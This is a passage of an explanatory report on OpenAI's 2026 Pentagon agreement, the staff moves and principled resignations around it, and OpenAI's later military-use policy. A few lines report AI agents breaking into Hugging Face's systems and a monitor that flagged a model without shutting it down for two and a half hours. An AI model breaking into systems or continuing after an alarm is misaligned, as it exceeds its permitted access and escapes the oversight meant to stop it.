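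Claude gained more in relative terms than ChatGPT lost. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if one per cent of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent.

Claude had made most of its climb up the chart before the dispute's last weekend. It ranked 124th on 28 January and was a little more than 20 places from the top by 22 February. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was already in the news by then, but OpenAI had not signed anything.

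Claude was still first and ChatGPT second on 7 March, the day Kalinowski resigned. Two days later The American Bazaar (2026) reported on a boycott campaign called QuitGPT. But Sensor Tower's analysis stops at 3 March, and there appears to be no public evidence that uninstalls stayed high after that first week or so. Some of the people who deleted the app may never have come back, but OpenAI easily replaced them. By August ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, according to DoNews' *硅谷AI大逃杀* (2026), a Chinese column on the two companies.

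### Max Schwarzer's move to Anthropic

On 3 March, the day of the staff meeting, Max Schwarzer announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. He was a vice president of research and ran post-training, in which developers further train a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, so that it can follow instructions and solve problems. His team had delivered several versions of GPT-5, and he had earlier led post-training for the reasoning models o1 and o3, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*.

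Schwarzer gave his reasons in the post, which exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quoted at length. He wrote that he had been thinking about returning to technical research "for quite some time" and wanted to "get back into the weeds" of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and being rewarded for success. Many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the last couple of years, and he was impressed by the company's "talent, research taste and values". He praised his colleagues at OpenAI and said they would do well without him.

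The published passages do not mention the Pentagon, the agreement or military work. Two phrases could allude to them, but Schwarzer did not explain either. He looked forward to supporting his friends at Anthropic "at this important time", which might refer to the company's dispute with the Pentagon or to its rapid growth. The word "values" might also refer to the dispute, or to how Anthropic treats safety research or how its staff treat each other.

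Others linked Schwarzer's departure to the Pentagon agreement, though he had not. *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026) described it as part of a "values-driven migration", a phrase it attributed to unnamed industry analysts. It also said he left "mere hours" after OpenAI formalized the deal, as did the Times of India's headline. The agreement was four days old when he left, and OpenAI had announced the amendment the day before. A vice president's move to a competitor usually takes longer than four days to arrange, and Schwarzer's remark about "quite some time" suggests that his did too.

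Kalinowski's departure is more clearly linked to the agreement than Schwarzer's, because she named the agreement as her reason. She announced no new employer, saying only that she would take some time and stay in "responsible physical AI". *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) is a fair headline for her departure, but would not be for his. On 10 March, a week after Schwarzer's post, Nolan wrote that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, and named only Kalinowski.

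Kalinowski also had no announced job offer, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation for her resignation. When someone leaves for a direct rival, a better offer is always a possible motive, whatever the person says in public. Schwarzer joined Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but he said he went because his friends worked there and he could do the research he missed. He stepped down from vice president to member of technical staff, which fits his wish to do research himself.

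### Hiring in both directions

OpenAI was losing staff to Anthropic long before the Pentagon agreement. The most commonly cited figures were published in May 2025 by SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through public data. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the equivalent ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one.

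| Company | Retention over two years, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |

If the eight-to-one ratio is a simple count of moves, part of it reflects the companies' relative size. For example, if OpenAI had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic 1,000, and 80 moved to Anthropic while 10 moved to OpenAI, the count would be eight to one, but an engineer at OpenAI would be less than three times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic (2.7 per cent against 1 per cent). Published sources define the retention figures differently. Fortune describes them as covering people hired in the last two years, while The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) describes them as the share who stay for two years. A company that has just hired a lot of people will look better on the first definition, because most of them have had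 little time to leave.

Anthropic continued to attract well-known people in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He was not a direct loss to OpenAI, because he had left well before that. In June, Google lost two senior researchers in one week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper of the protein-structure project AlphaFold went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

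The clearest move in the opposite direction was Cat Wu's. She had led product work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool and one of its most successful products. On 3 November she announced that she had left Anthropic, and a day later she said she was joining OpenAI to run product management for its core products. She expressed respect for OpenAI and mentioned its more than a billion users, according to 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026).

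信報's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* reported that Wu was one of three important employees to leave Anthropic in less than two weeks, just before the company went public. Another was Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code. On 25 November, 财闻's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) relayed a report that he was also going to OpenAI, but neither he nor the company had confirmed it.

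Schwarzer's move doesn't show that OpenAI's staff disapproved of the Pentagon agreement. By the same reasoning, Wu's move would show that Anthropic's staff had come to approve of it, which nobody has suggested.

### Pay, shares, research and values

Pay probably explains a good deal of the movement of staff between AI companies. Fortune described AI companies in 2025 as scrambling to keep researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes". But several companies can pay very large salaries, so pay alone better explains why people move than why they choose Anthropic.

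Shares may better explain the moves. DoNews reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion within months in 2026, and both companies were preparing to go public. Someone who joined Anthropic in March and received shares had a good chance of seeing them grow in value. A listing can also make leaving easier, because employees who can soon sell their shares have less reason to wait. No published account gives the terms on which Schwarzer or Wu changed jobs, so it is unclear whether shares influenced either of them.

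Schwarzer put research freedom first among his reasons. This is easy to believe because he gave up a title for it, and because running a large team leaves a scientist little time for science. It doesn't show whether OpenAI restricts research more than Anthropic does, since he might have got the same job at OpenAI by asking for it.

Kalinowski's resignation is good evidence that values matter to some people, but she did not announce a move to Anthropic when she left. Some of Anthropic's staff were also unhappy with their employer. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing a revolt led by elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

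A DoNews column gave a more ordinary explanation for the wider run of exits from OpenAI. It counted twelve executives and other senior people who left between March and August, including Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. It attributed the departures mainly to the company's shift from consumer subscriptions to selling to businesses, which meant rebuilding its sales and management before a stock market listing.

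Two departures in one week are too few to settle any of this. If OpenAI keeps 67 per cent of its staff over two years and people leave at a steady rate, it loses about 18 per cent a year. With an illustrative staff of 3,000, that would be about ten departures a week, with or without a military contract. Reporters wrote about Kalinowski and Schwarzer because both were senior and the timing was striking, but not about the employees who read the same contract and stayed.

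To show that the agreement drove people to Anthropic, someone would need to count the moves from OpenAI each month before and after 27 February and check whether they rose above the earlier rate. Comparing them with moves from Google to Anthropic over the same months would help, because Anthropic's growth attracted Google's staff too. In the months when Google had no classified agreement of its own, a rise at OpenAI alone would suggest that OpenAI's agreement was the cause. The retention figures people still quote are from May 2025, nine months before the agreement, so they can't show its effect.

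## Resignations on principle at OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

People had been leaving OpenAI over its conduct for more than five years when Kalinowski resigned. A resignation on principle is one that the person publicly attributes to an objection to the employer's conduct. Max Schwarzer's move to Anthropic and the May 2024 exit of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, do not meet that definition. Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever's own statement seemed to suggest he was not leaving over safety. Many people had assumed he was, because he had taken part in the brief removal of Altman in November 2023, although he then apologized for it.

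The table lists the best-documented cases that do fit.

| Person and date | Work at OpenAI | Objection | Next step | What followed at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, December 2020 | Vice president of research | Safety, but mainly distrust of the leaders | Co-founded Anthropic | Mira Murati took on research, product and safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Safety: too little research for the risk | AI forecasting | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms |
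| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of "superalignment" | Safety losing out to commerce | Anthropic | OpenAI broke up the team; its board formed a safety committee |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior policy adviser | Too little freedom to publish | Independent policy research | OpenAI disbanded his team |
| Rosie Campbell, late 2024 | Policy researcher | Safety: no place left for her work | A break | No known change |
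| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Research scientist | Commerce: the company's incentives | Harvard, where she already had a fellowship | No known change |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, March 2026 | Robotics hardware and operations | Government use: a rushed agreement | A break | None that OpenAI linked to her exit |
| David Robinson, by October 2026 | Safety reports | Safety: reliance on trial and error | None reported | OpenAI described tighter security and monitoring |

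### The founders of Anthropic

Amodei's departure looked friendly at the time. OpenAI (2020) wrote on 29 December that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman thanked him, and Amodei told his coworkers he was "really proud of the work we've done together". The group, which included Jack Clark and Chris Olah, founded Anthropic in 2021.

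Amodei has since given a much harsher account. In an interview for Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that he and OpenAI had disagreed about safety, but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was hard to stay because he felt he could not trust the people in charge or believe the reasons they gave for what they did. Business Today (2026) summarized this as a departure over AI safety and governance, leaving out his distrust of the leadership. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he similarly said that he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements.

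Amodei's two interviews agree with each other, but he gave them years after leaving, as the head of OpenAI's main competitor. His warm farewell in 2020 is no better as evidence, because people who are about to start a company have good reasons to leave politely. His later explanation is nearly the opposite of Kalinowski's "principle, not people". He says he could have lived with the disagreements if he had trusted the people.

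OpenAI announced in the same post that Mira Murati would become senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety a key part of her new role. Since Amodei had helped set the research direction, her appointment was at least partly a way to fill the gap he left.

### Kokotajlo and Leike

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly" in building artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He had expected OpenAI to invest much more in safety research as its models improved. *OpenAI #8*, a post by thezvi, includes his full statement and quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who reported that Kokotajlo told Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, according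 to Kokotajlo, but not much changed. Kalinowski, by contrast, has never said whether she raised her objection inside the company.

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), published on 17 May.

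Outsiders can check Leike's complaint against OpenAI's mid-2023 pledge to give the superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had spread the pledge over four years, so most of the computing power could still have been to come, but the company broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

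On 28 May OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which Paul Nakasone joined in June. Leike went to Anthropic and continued the same kind of research there.

### What it cost to speak

When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI asked him to sign papers containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticize the company. According to the papers and his correspondence with OpenAI, if he refused, he would lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned by working there, after 60 days. Many employers offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people already had. Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it", and he refused to sign.

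Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, was in a similar position, although OpenAI had fired him. By his account, which thezvi summarizes, he refused to sign the company's exit documents in exchange for equity worth close to a million dollars. He also said that OpenAI's personnel department had warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI officially said it fired him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the dispute, but employees who heard it could easily conclude that complaining to the board was risky too.

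Vox exposed the exit terms in May 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Vox report, people leaving OpenAI described a culture in which raising safety concerns was discouraged or came second to product speed. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo welcomed the promise but complained that the company had "only course-corrected under public pressure". Thezvi objected that promising not to enforce an agreement is very different from cancelling it, and a cautious former employee might well have kept quiet anyway.

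The terms make the record before May 2024 hard to interpret, because people who left without criticizing OpenAI may have been content or may have wanted to keep their shares.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for what became known as a "right to warn". Seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there and signed anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

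The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell anyone. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly concern illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories worried about were not illegal. They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested pay.
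2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The letter's fourth principle was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that staff at the leading laboratories had always been free to voice their worries in public as long as they did not share confidential information, and that the letter put that trust at risk. The signatories accepted that employees should first try a good anonymous process once one existed. Until then, each employee would have had to decide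 alone when disclosure was justified, so Achiam's objection was reasonable. His claim that staff could speak freely is harder to reconcile with the fact that four of his colleagues signed anonymously.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that the company would keep engaging with governments, civil society and other communities around the world. OpenAI listed almost the same groups in its response to Kalinowski in 2026.

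By then OpenAI had dropped the terms that threatened departing employees' equity, and Kalinowski could criticize the Pentagon agreement on the day she left. But she would not "share any internal details". This was roughly the arrangement Achiam preferred, in which people can voice opinions but must protect secrets. She could call the decision rushed, but could not publish anything that would let outsiders check whether it was. The gap in whistleblower law also mattered in her case, because an employee who revealed a use that "all lawful purposes" allows would not be reporting a crime.

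### Brundage, Campbell and Hitzig

Miles Brundage, who had resigned on principle from Axon's AI ethics panel in 2022, left OpenAI in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He had advised the company on "AGI readiness", meaning how well it and the world were prepared for more capable AI. He wanted to publish freely and be more independent, and he said OpenAI had offered to support his new work.

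When he resigned as an adviser to Axon, eight of the other eleven advisers resigned with him, and the company halted its armed-drone project the same day, at least temporarily. He resigned from OpenAI alone, and the company disbanded his team.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, resigned soon afterwards. In a message to colleagues that she later published, she wrote that she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her kind of work, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities. She was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She reminded those who stayed that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and warned that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

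Steven Adler, another safety researcher, explained his departure in January 2025 by calling the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His complaint was about all the leading companies, so it is less clearly an objection to OpenAI's conduct.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI and a junior fellow at Harvard, objected to the company's commercial incentives. She criticized them in The New York Times in February 2026, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had already discussed how a company's interests can diverge from those of its users, and why AI companies need strong governance, in an interview recorded weeks before she left, The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*. She also discussed the many people who bring medical questions to ChatGPT, which helps explain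 why its sources of income matter.

Hitzig, who was worried about advertising, resigned about a month before Kalinowski, who was worried about the military. Both thought OpenAI was making important decisions without a good enough process.

### Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets the company's rules for handling the most serious risks from its models, and he oversaw the safety reports for twelve major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). On 3 October 2026, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic.

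Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay, describes another failure soon after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand.

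Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping a reactor or an airliner safe. He also wanted better science for making sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger models.

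OpenAI's reply was more specific than the one Kalinowski got. The company said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson left shortly after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

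### How Kalinowski's case differs

Kalinowski was the only one of the eight who worked on hardware, and the only one whose objection concerned a government customer. Most of the others had spent years on AI safety or policy and had firsthand knowledge of the issues they raised. Leike knew how much computing power his team had received, and Robinson had overseen the safety reports. No one has shown that Kalinowski had comparable knowledge of the Pentagon agreement.

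Kalinowski's distance from the subject also helped her credibility in one respect, because her robotics team had nothing obvious to gain from a longer discussion of surveillance. A safety researcher who says the company should spend more on safety is asking for resources for his own field, so a sceptic can discount that a little.

Kalinowski objected to one agreement and announced her resignation eight days after OpenAI reached it. OpenAI could in principle have answered her objection with a new rule for approving military contracts. Campbell and Kokotajlo objected to the direction of the whole company, which no single decision could fix. Campbell wrote about a year of unsettling changes, and Kokotajlo had pressed Altman the year before leaving.

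Kalinowski's courtesy was less unusual than the coverage made it seem. Kokotajlo told his former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them, and Robinson called his "smart" and hard-working. Amodei was the exception, but he attacked the leaders' honesty only years later. Robinson also complained about process, in an essay largely about how OpenAI makes decisions. He thought the company's whole culture was broken, whereas Kalinowski's complaint was that one decision had needed more deliberation.

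### Leave or stay?

On 8 October 2026, five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio urged AI researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In an open letter published by the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) accepted that they had "real reasons to continue", especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

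Bengio also drew on his own career, writing that he had played down the risks of AI for years because he loved the work. He called this motivated reasoning. His account is relevant to anyone with an interesting, well-paid job at an AI company. Bengio has an interest in the matter too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he told readers that it lacked "time, and people like you".

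The usual argument against resigning is that someone less careful will take the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, found a version of this belief among many of the safety researchers he knew at AI companies. They felt that their companies were trapped in a race, that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains why he was joining METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He doubted that governments would find the will to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. His answer works best for people who have other useful work to go to, because an engineer who leaves to do something unrelated gives up influence inside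 the company without gaining any outside it.

Another argument for staying is that somebody should be in a position to raise the alarm. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes this seriously but gives three reasons to doubt it. Companies will probably share their most important secrets only with senior staff, an employee can raise the alarm only once, and a warning has to be clear to be useful.

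Kalinowski had no known access to the Pentagon talks, so she would have been badly placed to monitor how the military used OpenAI's models. She could resign only once, and she did so over a contract whose worst uses were still hypothetical. Her warning was also hard to act on because she could not say what had gone wrong inside the company.

Outsiders learned more about a dozen models from the safety reports Robinson's team wrote, and OpenAI would probably have released those models without the reports. His work is a good counterexample to what some people think, which is that safety staff do harm by staying because they make a company look more responsible than it is. In the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, for example, one participant would rather the laboratories left "close-to-ceremonial roles" empty and were open about their recklessness.

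The strongest reason to worry about resignations is their effect on the people who remain. If a team of 30 has 12 critics of the company's direction and six of them leave, the share of critics falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining critics may then find it harder to speak up, or decide to leave too. Campbell's message fits this pattern, since she left after OpenAI had lost Brundage and disbanded the team. Kokotajlo seems to have seen the danger, because he asked his former colleagues to keep "pushing for transparency from the inside".

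People with enough authority can object and stay. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this and that OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in. A chief scientist can say this at little risk, but employees with less power can also be heard if many speak at once, as OpenAI's staff did in the days before the company amended the Pentagon agreement.

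Employees who resign and those who stay can also support each other. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction, important staff members who still worked there publicly endorsed his view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Their support made it hard to dismiss him as one unhappy employee. Public attention to AI risk then surged, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that the heads of AI companies also added to it by calling for a slowdown.

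Someone who leaves can even return with more power. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in early 2021. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. Few people get such an offer, so his example is of limited use to an ordinary engineer.

The case for staying was weaker for Kalinowski than for most of the others because she worked in a hardware laboratory. Bengio was writing to safety researchers, whose absence might weaken a company's safeguards.

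### Quiet exits and later changes

The table leaves out anyone who resigned over an objection but didn't state it publicly. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, among the departures from OpenAI's research on long-term safety. Some may have shared Leike's complaint and others may have wanted a different job, so it would be wrong to count either all or none of them as protesters.

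William Saunders resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024 and said "no comment" when someone asked him why. In June he signed the open letter. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders later explained on a podcast that he had not wanted to work for the "Titanic of AI". A list of resignations on principle drawn up in spring 2024 would have missed him. Such a list could also miss people who left in March 2026 after reading the Pentagon agreement.

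It is just as easy to give a resignation too much credit. OpenAI changes its products, staff and policies all the time, so something relevant will often happen after a departure by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the company makes one notable safety change a month on average, at random times. The chance that at least one falls within a month of any given resignation is:

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

The 2024 change to OpenAI's exit terms is the most likely case of a resignation having a real effect. Kokotajlo refused to sign the terms, so he was free to talk about them. Reporters published the documents, and OpenAI changed the terms within days. The documents probably had more influence than the resignation itself. If he had resigned and signed, he would have promised not to criticize OpenAI publicly.

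In most of the other cases, either nothing connects the resignation to a change at OpenAI or the change came first. OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests, fits Robinson's demand for more caution, but it was reported several days before his essay appeared. The amendment to the Pentagon agreement also came before Kalinowski left.

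## OpenAI's military work and robotics after the resignation

OpenAI's work for the Pentagon grew after Kalinowski left. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight, which did not include Anthropic, were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a smaller AI company.

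According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover two levels of network. Impact Level 6 is for information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7 is a not quite official name for the level above it, where the military keeps its most sensitive material. Officials said the tools would help with warfighting, intelligence and office work, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use them.

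### Whether classified use has begun

OpenAI's models were probably running on a classified network by the autumn, but no published account gives a starting date. The May announcement said that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their systems. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had approved the companies' models for both levels, but approval does not establish that the models were in use. In September The Intercept (2026) described AI tools as "now deployed" across the classified networks, and the records it had obtained included a contract for OpenAI's deployment there. That description covered several companies' tools, however, and a contract does not prove that OpenAI's models were being used.

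Installation can take months, even for a system that handles no classified data. OpenAI announced the unclassified version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on 9 February. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that in June the company expected a launch in early July. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August. That was 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

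Kalinowski complained that OpenAI acted too hastily. Installation and security testing take months after an agreement is signed, so another week of deliberation in February would have delayed the first classified use by about a week. Altman said he hurried to calm the Pentagon's dispute with the AI industry, a goal that did not depend on getting the models running sooner.

There appears to be no public report that the surveillance or weapons terms changed again after 2 March, or that anyone has breached them. The lack of reported breaches is only weak evidence that there were none, because someone who saw one on a classified network could not lawfully describe it to a reporter. It is unclear whether the May agreement replaced OpenAI's February agreement, added to it or only announced it again. The Pentagon's release did not mention any company's red lines.

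The May agreements also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, and it now had several companies to choose from. If OpenAI's filters blocked too many requests, officials could move the work to a competitor without a public quarrel. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon in February to offer the same terms to everyone.

One contract negotiation suggests that OpenAI can resist pressure from the Pentagon. The disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a modification of the company's 2025 contract. A separate document found by Biddle shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of that modification on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the Pentagon proposed the phrase and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. If he is right, OpenAI got the Pentagon to drop a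 request about refusals while Anthropic was losing its own dispute over usage policy. But The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

### The principles of 8 July

OpenAI published a general policy on military, intelligence and police work four months after Kalinowski resigned. It introduced the policy in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which says the policy also applies to the existing Pentagon agreement. OpenAI repeats the three red lines in the post: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

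The July post also gives the red lines a stronger status. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) said the red lines "guide" its work with the Pentagon, but the July post calls them "contractual restrictions". The published contract does not support that description for autonomous weapons, because its ban applies only where law or policy requires human control.

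The principles are less strict than the red line on weapons. They reject systems that find and attack targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and without limits set by people. Kalinowski also used the phrase "human authorization" in March. OpenAI explains that it means people must make informed decisions about when to use the system, what type of target it may attack, for how long and over what area, but don't have to approve every action.

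Under that definition, a commander could approve a mission and leave a drone to choose its own targets within those limits. The Pentagon's directive would class that drone as an autonomous weapon. The red line bars OpenAI's technology from directing such weapons, but the principles could allow it.

OpenAI says the principles and the red line are consistent. They can be if the principles are a minimum for all its government customers and the red line is an extra restriction on the Pentagon. But if OpenAI expected to keep the red line permanently, it would have had little reason to write such detailed conditions for crossing it. Under the principles, uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed" and require "heightened scrutiny".

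In other respects the July text improves on the contract:

- It protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction from mass surveillance. The contract protects only "U.S. persons and nationals".
- It rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage people.
- It forbids a model from deciding by itself that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance. A person has to decide that, though not necessarily a judge.
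- It requires human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a model or lack time to check its work.

The last of these gives OpenAI a reason to object if an officer spends only a few seconds approving each bombing target, which the published contract permits.

OpenAI might not learn of such a case. In February the company said its arrangements would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In its principles, however, OpenAI refers to "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited" and relies mainly on government officials with the right access to oversee high-risk uses. This is probably a more realistic account of classified work, but it is a weaker promise because the officials work for the government they are checking.

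### Who decides now

Of everything OpenAI has published, the July policy comes closest to addressing Kalinowski's complaint about governance. The company hired David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the process and give his own judgment. It also held listening sessions for employees and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships, whereas in February most employees had only one meeting.

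OpenAI also promised "a set process" for applying the principles to new work. It would treat past decisions as precedents and share them with its staff as far as the law and security rules allowed.

OpenAI did not say who makes the decisions. The principles do not require a board vote, give the safety teams a veto or bar the company from announcing an agreement before its reviewers have read the final text. The precedents will also stay inside the company, so outsiders cannot compare decisions. OpenAI did not connect the policy to Kalinowski. Other employees had complained about the same haste, and the public backlash had already made the company amend the contract, so it had other reasons to write the policy.

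Two former Pentagon officials are now involved in this work. Broadband Breakfast reported that by late November Caroline Zier was in charge of OpenAI's limits on military use. Dan Driscoll, whose hiring OpenAI announced on 2 November, advises it on national security. He had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier, which raises a concern about conflicts of interest. An official who expects to work for a supplier may favour it while still in government, and afterwards can offer it contacts and inside knowledge that its competitors lack.

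Federal law restricts how former senior officials may lobby their old department in the first year after they leave, and OpenAI says Driscoll's job is to advise the company. There is no public evidence that he favoured OpenAI while he ran the Army. His experience could make the agreement's limits work better, because someone who knows how commanders use software can tell when a written limit would fail in practice. But people who have spent their careers inside the Pentagon may be inclined to trust its lawyers' view of what is lawful, and the published surveillance terms already depend heavily on that view.

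### Two courts, two answers on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not ended by December, and there was no public report of a settlement. Hegseth had relied on two different laws to label the company a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in separate courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
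| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
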